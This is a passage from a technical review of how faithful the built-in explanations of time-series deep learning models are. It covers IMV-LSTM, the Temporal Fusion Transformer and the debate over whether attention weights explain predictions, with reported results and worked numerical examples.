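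*Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) found that IMV-LSTM predicted deaths among intensive-care patients much better than a standard LSTM or a transformer. IMV-LSTM scored 0.769 on the area under the precision-recall curve, compared with 0.660 for the LSTM and 0.686 for the transformer. This measure suits rare outcomes, and a perfect score is 1. Keeping a separate memory for each variable evidently suits some tasks much better than others.

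### Retraining on the top half of the variables

To test the importance scores, Guo and colleagues ranked the variables, kept the top half, and trained a new network on those alone. If the ranking is good, the error should hardly rise. For comparison, they trained the same network on the top half of a second ranking, based on each variable's Pearson correlation with the target. Pearson correlation measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship.

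| Network and variables | PM2.5 | PLANT | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMV-Tensor, all variables | 24.29 | 156.32 | 0.009 |
| IMV-Tensor, top half by importance | 24.12 | 157.64 | 0.007 |
| IMV-Tensor, top half by correlation | 24.84 | 161.98 | 0.013 |
| RETAIN, all variables | 31.12 | 250.69 | 0.048 |
| RETAIN, top half by contribution | 49.25 | 226.38 | 0.060 |

IMV-Tensor lost almost no accuracy when half its variables were removed, and each pass through the data took about 11 seconds instead of 16. Its own ranking of the variables also worked better than a ranking by correlation on every dataset, though for Beijing the difference of 0.72 is not much larger than the standard error of 0.43.

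Correlation is a weak baseline because it considers one variable at a time and misses curved relationships. Guo and colleagues did not test a random half of the variables or a ranking computed after training. For the latter, they could have deleted each variable in turn from the trained network, ranked the variables by the rise in error, and retrained on the top half. Without this comparison, the test shows that the scores are useful for choosing variables, but not that learning them during training is better than computing them afterwards. The test also provides no evidence about the importance of time steps, because it removes whole variables.

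The room temperature data show that the test may reveal little about the order of the variables. In Guo and colleagues' ranking, the room's humidity, carbon dioxide and lighting come first, with importances of 0.34, 0.27 and 0.18. The other 14 variables all score below 0.017. The room's own past temperature is only fifth, although a room's temperature barely changes in a minute and its last value should be an excellent forecast. Keeping the top half of the list keeps past temperature along with the top three, so the retrained network could do well whether or not humidity deserved first place.

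RETAIN's poor result is also hard to interpret, because Guo and colleagues fed its selected variables back into RETAIN, which already forecast badly. Wang and colleagues used a fairer procedure on the electricity data, training the same standard LSTM on the top half of the variables in each model's ranking. The error was nearly the same with IMV-Tensor's variables (1.69) as with RETAIN's (1.70). It was 5.33 with IMV-Full's, so the top half of that ranking probably left out something essential.

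### Large weights and small effects

A variable can have a high weight even if changes in it have little effect on the forecast, because the weight measures how much the network relies on that variable's own forecast. Suppose the pressure row forecasts a PM2.5 level of 80 whatever the pressure, with a weight of 0.7, and the PM2.5 row forecasts the last measured level, with a weight of 0.3. If the weights stay fixed, a rise in the last level from 60 to 160 raises the combined forecast by 30, while a change in pressure has no effect. The posterior does not solve this problem, because if the true level is usually close to 80, the constant forecast will usually be right and pressure will get most of the credit.

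Something like this may have happened with snow, which Guo and colleagues list among the important variables for Beijing, although snow is rare there. In IMV-Tensor, the snow row receives only the snow series, so after any ten hours without snow it contains the same numbers and produces the same forecast, however dirty the air is. If the row has high importance in those hours, it cannot be because it carries information about them.

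Weights also misrepresent additive effects. Let y = 2a + b, where a and b vary independently around zero. The best forecast is 2a from a alone and b from b alone. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted average is 1.6a + 0.2b, which understates both effects. To get 2a + b, both weights would have to be 1, but they must sum to 1. IMV-Full could avoid this by letting b into a's row through the gates, but that row's forecast would then no longer depend on a alone. Guo and colleagues suggest adding rows to the matrix for interactions between variables, but leave this to future work.

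Even in IMV-Tensor, the variable weights depend on all the rows, because the softmax normalizes their scores together. A new wind reading can therefore change the weight given to the pressure forecast. RETAIN's contributions also leave out this indirect influence.

### Time within a row

Separate rows keep the variables from mixing, but time steps still mix within each row. Each hidden state in the wind speed row summarises all the wind readings up to that step, so its weight can't be attributed to a single reading.

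In the toy model from the introduction, IMV-Tensor could carry the first reading of variable 2 forward and put all its attention on that variable's last hidden state. The reported profile would then be (0, 0, 1), although the true one is (1, 0, 0).

The network also uses the last hidden state directly in the forecast, joining it to the weighted sum gⁿ without multiplying it by any temporal weight. A row's forecast could depend entirely on its last state, in which case the profile would have no bearing on the forecast. When Guo and colleagues report that past PM2.5 matters over about five hours, they are describing the attention weights, and the forecast could depend on earlier or later readings.

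Wang and colleagues designed DeLELSTM partly to separate old information from new. It runs a standard LSTM alongside separate rows like those of IMV-Tensor. At each step, it approximates the standard hidden state by a weighted sum of each row's previous state and latest change, using least squares to find the coefficients. It then forecasts from this approximation. Comparing the two coefficients for a variable gives its long-term and immediate importance. For Beijing, PM2.5's past mattered more than its newest reading. For temperature, dew point, snow and rain, the newest reading had almost all the importance after six in the morning.

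This addresses the right problem, but the scores use only the sizes of the coefficients, and a large coefficient adds little to the result if the row it multiplies contains tiny numbers. Wang and colleagues also criticise the attention-based models they compared, including both versions of IMV-LSTM, because the variable importance these models gave hardly changed over the day and did not distinguish between the variables ranked below the top one. They suggest that the hidden states at different steps may be too similar.

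### Three rankings for Beijing

Guo and colleagues support their Beijing ranking with an earlier study of the city's air. The same study has supported two other rankings:

- Guo and Lin put dew point first with 0.38, followed by wind speed with 0.35 and pressure with 0.07. Snow and rain shared last place with 0.04 each.
- Guo and colleagues name wind speed, pressure, snow and rain as the important variables.
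- Wang and colleagues rank wind speed first, followed by PM2.5 itself, dew point and temperature.

Snow and rain moved from the bottom of the first ranking to the important group in the second, and both rankings were judged consistent with domain knowledge. Guo and colleagues attribute the absence of dew point to its correlation with pressure, since a network can forecast well with only one of the two. That's plausible, and each ranking may be faithful to its own network. But if such different rankings can all agree with domain knowledge, that agreement is too easy to achieve to show that any of them is faithful.

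### Synthetic data with known causes

Guo and Lin generated a target series that depended on its own past and on two of ten other series. Their network gave those two series the highest importance, 0.18 each, but two irrelevant series came close with 0.17 and 0.15. The target's own past received 0.01. A reader could not have separated the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones by their scores alone.

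*Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions* (Barić, Fumić and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader test of IMV-LSTM, DUAL and two other attention models on ten synthetic datasets. It examined the attention weights, not the posterior importance I. IMV-LSTM was the only model whose variable weights were correct on most of the datasets examined. Its weights showed clearly that each series depended only on its own past in the datasets where this was true, and they were correct but less clear-cut when two series generated each other.

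The temporal weights were less reliable. In the first of these cases, the true influences came equally from three and seven steps earlier, but the weights were larger towards the end of the window. Barić and colleagues suspect that the recurrent layers are the cause. A hidden state that already summarises earlier steps would produce this pattern.

IMV-LSTM's variable weights failed to identify the right variables in two datasets. In the first, two of the series copied either the first series or the fourth, depending on whether the first had recently been above 0.5. The weights instead pointed to each series' own past. The forecasts were also poor, so the network may not have learned the rule, and the weights could still accurately describe what it did. In the second dataset, one series was the average of earlier values of two others, and the weights were wrong even though the network's forecasts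 were almost perfect.

Barić and colleagues conclude that a network can predict well without learning how the data arose. In an extreme case, the series settled at constant values, so the network could forecast correctly from any of them without identifying which ones had generated the data. Its weights were completely wrong when compared with the series that had. The weights were much more accurate when the series behaved chaotically and a good forecast required the right inputs.

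For a simulated magnet, Barić and colleagues mention training IMV-LSTM on the squared error of its output instead of the mixture loss, which makes these results harder to apply to the original design. With squared error, nothing forces each μₙ to be a good forecast by itself, so wₙ no longer measures how reliable variable n's forecast is.

### Built-in scores against post-hoc scores

Meng and colleagues compared IMV-LSTM's built-in scores with 11 post-hoc methods on the same trained network, a comparison missing from the original experiments. The data covered 43,005 intensive-care stays, with 164 variables at each of the first 24 hours, so each method had to rank 3,936 inputs per patient. Meng and colleagues used the attention scores because the global vector I could not rank the inputs for an individual patient.

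For each method, they replaced the highest-ranked 10 per cent of inputs with average values in both the training and the test data, trained a new network on the altered data and measured its accuracy. They repeated this with 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on, and summarised the results as the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area is better because it means that removing the inputs the method ranked highest reduced accuracy more.

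| Source of the ranking | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.669 |
| Plain gradients | 0.566 |
| IMV-LSTM's built-in scores | 0.533 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.465 |
| Replacing one input at a time | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.382 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. ArchDetect, the best method, measures how much the output changes when a single reading is added to an otherwise blank record. The built-in scores were far better than random, but five of the 11 post-hoc methods beat them. When accuracy was measured by AUC instead, eight did.

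Retraining avoids testing a network on unfamiliar inputs, but the new network can learn to use whatever inputs remain. The test therefore measures which inputs contain information about survival that the others lack. An input that the original network relied on may score poorly if another reading can replace it. Zheng and colleagues also report poor faithfulness for the built-in explanations of existing interpretable forecasters.

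The 11 post-hoc methods scored from 0.382 (best) to 0.684 (worst) on IMV-LSTM. The worst method, which blanks out blocks of neighbouring inputs, did slightly worse than a random order. The results therefore do not favour post-hoc explanation in general, and a user who picked one of these methods without testing it could easily have done worse than with the scores IMV-LSTM itself produces.

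## Temporal Fusion Transformer: variable weights and time attention in one forecaster

IMV-LSTM forecasts a single step ahead and treats every input as a series of past readings. A grocery chain planning its stock needs a forecast for each of the next 30 days, and can also use information such as the location of each store and the dates of coming holidays. Lim, Arık and colleagues designed the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) for such problems (*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, 2019). The network computes one set of weights for variables and another for time steps, and its designers present both as explanations.

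### Three sets of inputs

TFT sorts its inputs into three sets. Static inputs, such as a store's number or city, stay the same throughout a series. Past inputs are readings up to the present, including past values of the target. Known future inputs are facts about the forecast period that are available in advance, such as holidays and planned promotions. Calendar variables belong to both the past and future sets, so the network weights them twice.

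The Retail dataset of daily grocery sales has all three. The network uses 90 days of records to forecast the next 30 days for more than 130,000 combinations of product and store. For each future day, it outputs a median forecast and a low and a high one that should enclose the actual value 80 per cent of the time.

### Variable selection weights

At each time step t, a small network fⱼ turns the reading of variable j into a vector of features. Every variable has its own small network, so the features for sales contain information about sales only. A further network reads all the variables in the set, along with a summary of the static inputs, and gives each variable a score. A softmax converts the scores into the variable selection weights vₜⱼ, and the network adds up the weighted features:

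zₜ = Σⱼ vₜⱼ fⱼ(xₜⱼ).

The weights are positive and sum to one within each set. The network computes new weights for every time step and every example, so a variable can matter on one day and hardly at all on the next.

### Attention with shared values

An LSTM processes the vectors zₜ in order, from the past through the forecast period, and produces a new vector for each time step. For each forecast day, an attention layer then computes a weighted sum of these vectors up to and including that day.

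Transformers usually run several attention computations, or heads, side by side. Each head transforms the input vectors into its own set of values, then adds these up using its own weights. Because the values differ between heads, the average of the heads' weights is hard to interpret. Suppose head A gives two time steps the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average weight is 0.5 for both steps. But if head A's values are both 10 and head B's are both 1, the first step contributes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 to the total and the second contributes 1.9.

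Lim and colleagues make all heads share one set of values and average their results:

output = Σₙ (average weight of step n) × (value of step n).

The network now multiplies each value by its average weight. If the average weight is 0.5 and the shared value is 4 at both steps, each step contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2. The heads can still focus on different time steps, so the layer keeps some of the flexibility of ordinary multi-head attention.

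### From weights to explanations

Lim and colleagues explain the model as a whole by collecting each variable's selection weights over the test set and reporting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The table shows some of their results, including two from the Electricity dataset (hourly consumption of 370 customers) and one from the Volatility dataset (daily price swings of stock indices).

| Dataset and set | Variable | 10th | 50th | 90th |
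|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, static | Item number | 0.198 | 0.230 | 0.251 |
| Retail, static | Store number | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.170 |
| Retail, past | Sales | 0.304 | 0.324 | 0.353 |
| Retail, past | Day of week | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Retail, future | National holiday | 0.145 | 0.220 | 0.242 |
| Electricity, past | Hour of day | 0.437 | 0.462 | 0.473 |
| Electricity, past | Power consumption | 0.342 | 0.359 | 0.366 |
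| Volatility, future | Day of month | 0.069 | 0.635 | 0.913 |

The percentiles show how much each variable's weight varies from case to case, which an average would hide. The weight on past sales hardly varies, whereas the day of the month receives from 7 to 91 per cent of the weight given to future inputs in the Volatility dataset.

The weights in each set of variables sum to 1, so the size of a weight depends on how many other variables are in its set. In the Electricity dataset, the customer's identity is the only static input, so it receives a weight of 1.000 whether or not it is useful.

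The attention weights show which past steps the network uses. They peak at 24-hour intervals in Electricity and in Traffic, a dataset of hourly road use, and follow a weaker weekly pattern in Retail, although neither cycle was programmed into the network.

The variable rankings become harder to interpret when the variable weights are compared with the attention weights. In Retail, the day of the week has almost no weight among the past inputs, although attention follows a weekly cycle. The network may recognise weekends from the sales figures. In Electricity, the hour of day outranks past consumption, but the network may use the hour mainly to find the same hour on earlier days and retrieve the consumption from there. If so, the forecast could depend heavily on past consumption despite its lower weight.

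The third use of the weights is to find unusual periods. Lim and colleagues compare the attention pattern p at each moment with the average pattern q, using the distance

√(1 − Σⱼ √(pⱼ qⱼ)),

which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no overlap. With two time steps, an average pattern of (0.5, 0.5) and a current pattern of (0.9, 0.1), the distance is 0.32. They average it over the forecast days and flag values above 0.3. For the S&P 500 share index, the flagged periods coincide with high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. Attention was spread evenly over the past in calm periods and concentrated on sharp changes in turbulent ones. But volatility is the very series that the network forecasts, so a user could find the same periods by looking at the data. The experiment doesn't test whether the attention distance gives an earlier or better warning.

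TFT could in principle provide variable-wise temporal importance, because it computes selection weights at every time step. In the introduction's toy model, combining attention of (1/3, 0, 2/3) with selection weights of 1 for variable 2 at step 1 and variable 1 at step 3 would reproduce the true table exactly. Lim and colleagues instead pool the selection weights over time and present attention separately, so their charts show only the totals.

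### Accuracy and ablations

In the 2019 experiments, TFT had the lowest error on all four datasets. Its P50 loss, the total absolute error of the median forecasts divided by the total size of the series, was on average 7 per cent below that of the next best model. The corresponding loss for the high forecasts, P90, was 9 per cent lower. On Electricity, TFT's P50 loss was 0.055, against 0.059 for another transformer.

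Later comparisons are mixed. Nicola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting*, forecast the load of a university building in Palermo with an average error of 7.4 per cent, a quarter below their competing models. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, forecast the load of a German grid operator a week ahead. TFT's root mean squared error was 391 megawatts, about the same as that of boosted decision trees (387) and much higher than that of a standard transformer (263). TFT's results varied more between training runs, and it made large errors just before Christmas. Its attention cannot use later time steps, so the forecast for the first days of a week could not account for holidays at the end of it. A designer could remove this restriction, which is unrelated to the explanations.

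Lim and colleagues also ran an ablation study, in which they replaced one part of the network at a time and retrained it. Replacing the LSTM or the computed attention weights raised the P90 loss by more than 6 per cent on average. Replacing the selection weights with learned constants that were the same for every example raised it by about 4 per cent.

These results show that the parts improve forecasts, but not that the weights rank variables correctly. In the second result, forecasts improve when the weights can change with the inputs, so the network probably uses the weights themselves to pass on information. A variable can then influence the forecast by changing other variables' weights, and its own weight doesn't measure that influence.

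### Influence that bypasses the weights

Suppose a past day has two variables, sales and a holiday flag, and each feature is a single number, 4 for sales and always 0 for the flag. On a holiday, the selection weights are 0.4 for sales and 0.6 for the flag, so the weighted sum is 1.6. On an ordinary day, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the sum is 3.6. Setting the flag therefore cuts the result by more than half, but only by changing the weights, because the flag's own feature adds nothing to the sum. RETAIN's contributions don't capture this kind of influence either.

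Variables with equal weights can also contribute unequally to the sum. If the feature is 4 for sales and 1 for the oil price, and both have a weight of 0.5, sales contributes 2 and the oil price 0.5. TFT reduces such differences by rescaling each feature vector to a standard size, but standard rescaling layers then multiply the entries by learned factors, which can differ between variables. A large feature may also stay nearly constant as the variable changes, so that it adds a lot to the sum but carries little information about the variable.

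In TFT, as in IMV-LSTM, an LSTM mixes information across time steps before attention weights them. Since TFT's LSTM continues into the forecast period, even the vector for a future day can contain a summary of the entire past. The network could put all its attention on that one vector and still base its forecast on old readings.

Finally, a connection leads around the attention block altogether. In simplified form,

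result = normalise(LSTM output + gate × output of the attention block),

where the network computes the gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, for each case. If the gate is close to 0, the forecast depends almost entirely on the LSTM output. The attention weights still exist, and a chart of them would look no different, but they have almost no effect. Lim and colleagues added this connection on purpose, so that the network can act as a simpler model when the data don't call for attention. The gate values would tell a user how far to rely on the attention chart, but the published explanations leave them out.

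A similar gated connection lets the network bypass the LSTM. If the gate blocks the LSTM's output, each vector contains only the readings of its own time step, and the attention weights become easier to trust. The meaning of the weights therefore depends on what a particular network has learned, not just on its architecture.

### Checks on the selection weights

Hertel and colleagues wrote a program that generates artificial electricity loads with daily, weekly and yearly rhythms, a holiday effect and a variable that scales the load up or down. Two further inputs were pure noise. They computed Shapley values for the program itself and compared the selection weights with these values, which they treated as the correct answer.

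TFT forecast these loads as accurately as a standard transformer did, but neither its past weights, its future weights, nor any linear combination of the two resembled the key. The noise inputs also received some weight, but this is a weak objection because a softmax never assigns exactly zero.

The mismatch rules out using the weights as a guide to how the data arose, as many applied papers do. It doesn't prove that the weights are unfaithful. Selection weights were never meant to be Shapley values, and Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that their key describes the data, from which a network may have learned something else.

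Feature permutation is a more direct check. It shuffles one variable's values and measures how much the trained network's forecasts get worse. Nicola and colleagues report that the built-in importance scores can conflict with this measure, confirming an earlier finding. Zheng and colleagues trained a cut-down TFT whose forecasts had 22 per cent more error than their own network's. In their separate deletion tests, the cut-down TFT's weights scored below zero on two of three datasets.

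Rankings based on selection weights are also unreliable when inputs overlap, because near-copies can share the weight in any proportion. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) gave the network rainfall from three sources and ranked the sources by their selection weights. For example, if rainfall should have a total weight of 0.6 and three near-copies split it equally, each gets 0.2 and ranks below a single radiation series with 0.25. *OmniTFT* (2025), which adapts the network to intensive-care data, identifies this spreading of weight as a problem and adds a penalty that pushes the weight towards one group of variables at a time. The penalty concentrates the weights but does not guarantee a correct ranking.

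Ke, Duan and Qian (2024), in *Interpretable mixture of experts for time series prediction*, forecast road speeds in Maryland and found that incidents, rain and the hour of day had more weight than past speed. They concluded that speed is driven by incidents or follows a periodic pattern. But they had used the speed data to clean their incident records, deleting reports without an abnormal slowdown and adding slowdowns that nobody had reported. The incident input therefore contained information about speed, so its weight partly reflects speed.

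### The case against LIME and SHAP

Lim and colleagues built explanations into the network partly because they considered the usual post-hoc methods unsuitable for time series. They argue that LIME and SHAP (a family of Shapley methods) ignore the order of time steps in their conventional form, because LIME fits a separate simple model for each data point and SHAP treats neighbouring steps as independent. Arik and Pfister (2021) repeated this claim in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, which presented TFT on Google's research blog. Neither publication tests the claim by comparing TFT's weights with LIME or SHAP scores.

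The argument is right about replacement values. SHAP has to estimate what the network would predict without certain inputs, and it commonly replaces them with values from other examples. Drawing each value separately can produce a series that could never occur. Hertel and colleagues mention a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon, and 30°C in winter. Deletion tests can have the same problem. SHAP is also slow. On the German load data Hertel and colleagues used, which had 2,184 inputs per forecast, a single explanation took about eight minutes, while TFT produced a forecast and its weights together in 0.03 seconds.

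The claim about order is weaker. SHAP doesn't need to represent the order of the time steps, because it runs the trained network, which processes them in order. On the introduction's toy model, a Shapley method correctly credits variable 2 at step 1 without using their order itself. LIME treats each data point separately, but so does any local explanation, including TFT's weights for a single forecast. LIME and SHAP scores can be averaged over a test set, just as TFT's weights can.

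Replacing related inputs together avoids some of the impossible series. Hertel and colleagues used 13 groups, one for each of the past seven days of load and one for each other variable. With these groups, an explanation took 3.5 seconds. On the artificial data, however, both the grouped and ungrouped scores still differed from the answer key for important inputs such as past load and hour of day, even though the key itself consisted of Shapley values. Conventional SHAP therefore had real problems on time series, as did the selection weights meant to replace it. Later Shapley methods take more account of time.

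SHAP scores also contain information that TFT's weights lack. Each score has a sign, so a user can see whether a cold day raised or lowered the forecast. A selection weight of 0.22 for national holidays doesn't show whether holidays increase sales. The SHAP scores for a forecast also add up to the difference between that forecast and a baseline.

### Emergency visits in Portugal

In *A Temporal Fusion Transformer for Long-term Explainable Prediction of Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Caldas and Soares (2022) used TFT to forecast how many non-urgent patients would visit emergency departments in Portugal's five health regions. The network predicted 28 days ahead because hospitals need time to plan staff rotas. Its average error was 9.87 per cent, compared with 10.32 for the best classical model and 11.14 for repeating the last week's figures.

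They then used the weights to draw conclusions about demand. The most important past variable was the share of emergency patients with respiratory problems, which they took as an early sign of influenza or Covid-19. Waiting time came second. Public holidays were the most important future input, which made sense because far fewer patients come on those days. Attention was highest for recent days and also peaked at weekends, perhaps because the network used past weekends to forecast coming ones.

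Caldas and Soares point out that the weights don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the forecast, and that the weights of past variables can't be compared with those of future variables, because separate networks compute them.

They are less careful in interpreting low weights. They concluded from the low weight on visits to local health centres that there was no clear interaction between the number of patients there and the number of non-urgent emergency patients. But health-centre visits could be closely related to emergency demand and still get a low weight if the respiratory share or the calendar already provided the same information. They had used a better test to decide whether to include data from the Covid-19 lockdowns. They trained models with and without that data, and left it out because it made forecasts worse. Retraining without the health-centre data would have shown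 whether the network needed it, but not whether the two kinds of visit are related.

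## Experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions

IMV-LSTM and the Temporal Fusion Transformer both use attention weights to indicate how important each time step is. In 2019 and 2020, researchers tested this interpretation on film reviews, news articles and hospital notes, and disagreed about the results. Papers from 2025 and 2026 apply similar tests to time series.

The experiments address two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether different weights on the same hidden states would change the prediction, and the other is whether a different input, such as another reading or word, would change it. The introduction's recurrent network for the toy model puts all its attention on the last step. Moving that weight to another step would change the output, so the weights correctly show which hidden state the network uses. But setting variable 2 at step 1 to zero also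 changes the output, from 3 to 2, so an input can affect the prediction even when its step has a weight of zero.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks on twelve text tasks. Two of the tasks used clinical notes, one to recognise diabetes and the other to tell chronic from acute anaemia. Their main network was an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, followed by one attention layer. They also trained a network without recurrence, in which each hidden state depends on a single word.

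They first compared the attention weights with two post-hoc scores: the gradient for each word, and leave-one-out, which deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, no recurrence |
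|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes notes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

For two-class tasks, the figures are for the class coded 0. A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about two thirds of the pairs in the same order.

Neither post-hoc score is a ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, and long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between the two post-hoc scores, which was more than 0.2 higher on average. The agreement with gradients in the last column is strong partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so without recurrence each word's gradient contains its own attention weight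 as a factor. Leave-one-out avoids this by rerunning the whole network, and its agreement with attention was still higher without recurrence, by about 0.375. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to arise because the recurrent layers mix information across words.

Next, they kept the hidden states and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and in many texts the output barely changed even though one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that differed by close to the maximum possible amount. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. The clearest exception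 was the notes of patients whom the network classified as diabetic. In these notes, a few specific words seem to determine the prediction, and shuffling the weights changed the output a lot.

These results often indicate that attention weights do not explain predictions, but the test is lenient for confident classifiers. Scores of −4 and −10 before the sigmoid give probabilities of about 0.018 and 0.00005, a difference of less than 0.02. Alternative weights could therefore change the score considerably and still count as equivalent. A forecast of temperature or load has no sigmoid to compress such a change, so the same search might find fewer alternatives.

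### Deleting weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested trained networks that sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings. They set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and recomputed the output from the same hidden states. In their main network, the last attention layer assigns a weight to each sentence of a text.

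On the Yahoo questions, deleting the highest weight changed the decision in 9.2 per cent of cases, and deleting another weight at random changed it in 1.8 per cent. Neither deletion changed it in 89.6 per cent of cases, compared with 84 to 88 per cent for the three sets of reviews. The highest weight clearly has more effect than a random one, but deleting it usually doesn't change the decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith because the texts are short (about six sentences on average for Yahoo). They suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

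To allow for such redundancy, they then deleted weights from the top of the ranking down until the decision changed. A better ranking requires fewer deletions. Ranking by attention weight often did better than a random order, but ranking the weights by the gradient of the decision did better still. In every network whose hidden states included context, the gradient ranking required fewer deletions than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it required more.

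A small example shows how the highest weight can have the least effect. Suppose three hidden states would by themselves give class scores of 2, 1 and 4, and their attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The combined score is 2.1. Deleting the highest weight moves it to 2.2, whereas deleting the lowest moves it to about 1.6. In general, deleting a weight α from a hidden state with score v changes the combined score c by

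α(c − v) / (1 − α).

The effect depends on both the hidden state's weight and its distance from the average. Gradients, unlike attention weights, account for this distance.

Networks also needed more deletions when their hidden states covered more context. Recurrent networks needed the most, networks whose hidden states covered only two neighbouring words on each side needed fewer, and networks without any context needed the fewest. In the networks without context, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradients, or better.

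Serrano and Smith deliberately set a low standard by asking only whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly, whatever those states contain, and attention met this standard only roughly. However, their measure is coarse because a deletion can change the class probabilities considerably without changing the predicted class.

### Equal weights, random seeds and transplanted weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

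Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every hidden state the same weight and retrained the network. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that were correct. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews. It fell by less than 0.01 on two news tasks, which they dropped from their further tests because weights that a network doesn't need cannot explain much. One of these was the baseball and hockey task, which has the lowest agreement in the table above.

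They then trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were similar across networks for single sentences from film reviews, but varied widely for patients without diabetes. This variation makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for this class less surprising, but it also makes the weights less reliable as explanations, because they depend on the random starting values.

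In a third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter put the LSTM's attention weights into a simple network that processes each word separately. They also tried attention weights from an adversary, a second LSTM trained to match the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
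|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's attention weights were better than those the simple network learned itself, so they do single out words that are informative for the task. But the LSTM may not have relied on those words to make its predictions.

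The adversary's results on film reviews support both sides. Its weights made the simple network perform worse than equal weights did, so they are not as good a guide to the text as the original weights. Yet the adversary itself reached an F1 of 0.905, as good as the ordinary LSTM's, with weights almost as far from the original ones as possible (a divergence of 0.615, where the limit is 0.693). Its recurrent layers must have carried the necessary information to the words its attention favoured. A single trained network, like a separate search for each text, can therefore combine accurate predictions with a useless attention map.

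Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should concern anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation, but they think it doesn't affect plausible explanations. How easily adversarial training can produce different weights depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to do so on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

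### Similar hidden states

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) propose a reason why different attention weights can give the same prediction. Attention computes a weighted average of the hidden states, so if those states are nearly alike, every set of weights gives nearly the same average. In the example with three hidden states, scores of 2, 2 and 2 would combine to 2 whatever the weights.

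Conicity measures how similar the hidden states are. It is the average cosine of the angle between each hidden state and the mean of them all, so it is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. Across the datasets tested, an ordinary LSTM had values from 0.43 to 0.77. Random directions would give values from 0.02 to 0.30, with higher values for short texts because each state makes up more of the mean.

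These figures are high, but "nearly alike" is too strong. A cosine of 0.77 still corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, and the angle doesn't show whether the states differ in a way that affects the output. Stronger evidence comes from two changes to the network that make the hidden states less similar:

- The **Orthogonal LSTM** removes from each new hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier ones.
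- The **Diversity LSTM** keeps the ordinary equations but adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to conicity times a constant.

For film reviews, the Diversity LSTM reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. Accuracy fell more for questions about CNN news articles, from 63.1 to 58.2 per cent with the Diversity LSTM and to 54.3 per cent with the Orthogonal LSTM. On some other tasks it rose. In both new networks, shuffling the weights now changed the predictions substantially, and on most tasks decisions changed after fewer deletions. Similar hidden states therefore seem to be a large part of the reason that weights can be changed without affecting predictions.

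The results for inputs are also encouraging. With the Diversity LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Punctuation makes up 11 per cent of the text in Yelp reviews, and its share of the attention dropped from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent. People who compared the two models' attention maps preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 62 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the task, but this shows only that its maps look plausible.

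The penalty makes hidden states diverse, but it does not ensure that each state represents the word at its own position. If every hidden state contained only the preceding word, the states would still differ and shuffling the attention weights would still affect the prediction, but each weight would point to the word after the one its state contains.

Similar hidden states may be a bigger problem in time series, where neighbouring readings are often almost equal. Wang and colleagues suspected that the hidden states in IMV-LSTM were similar.

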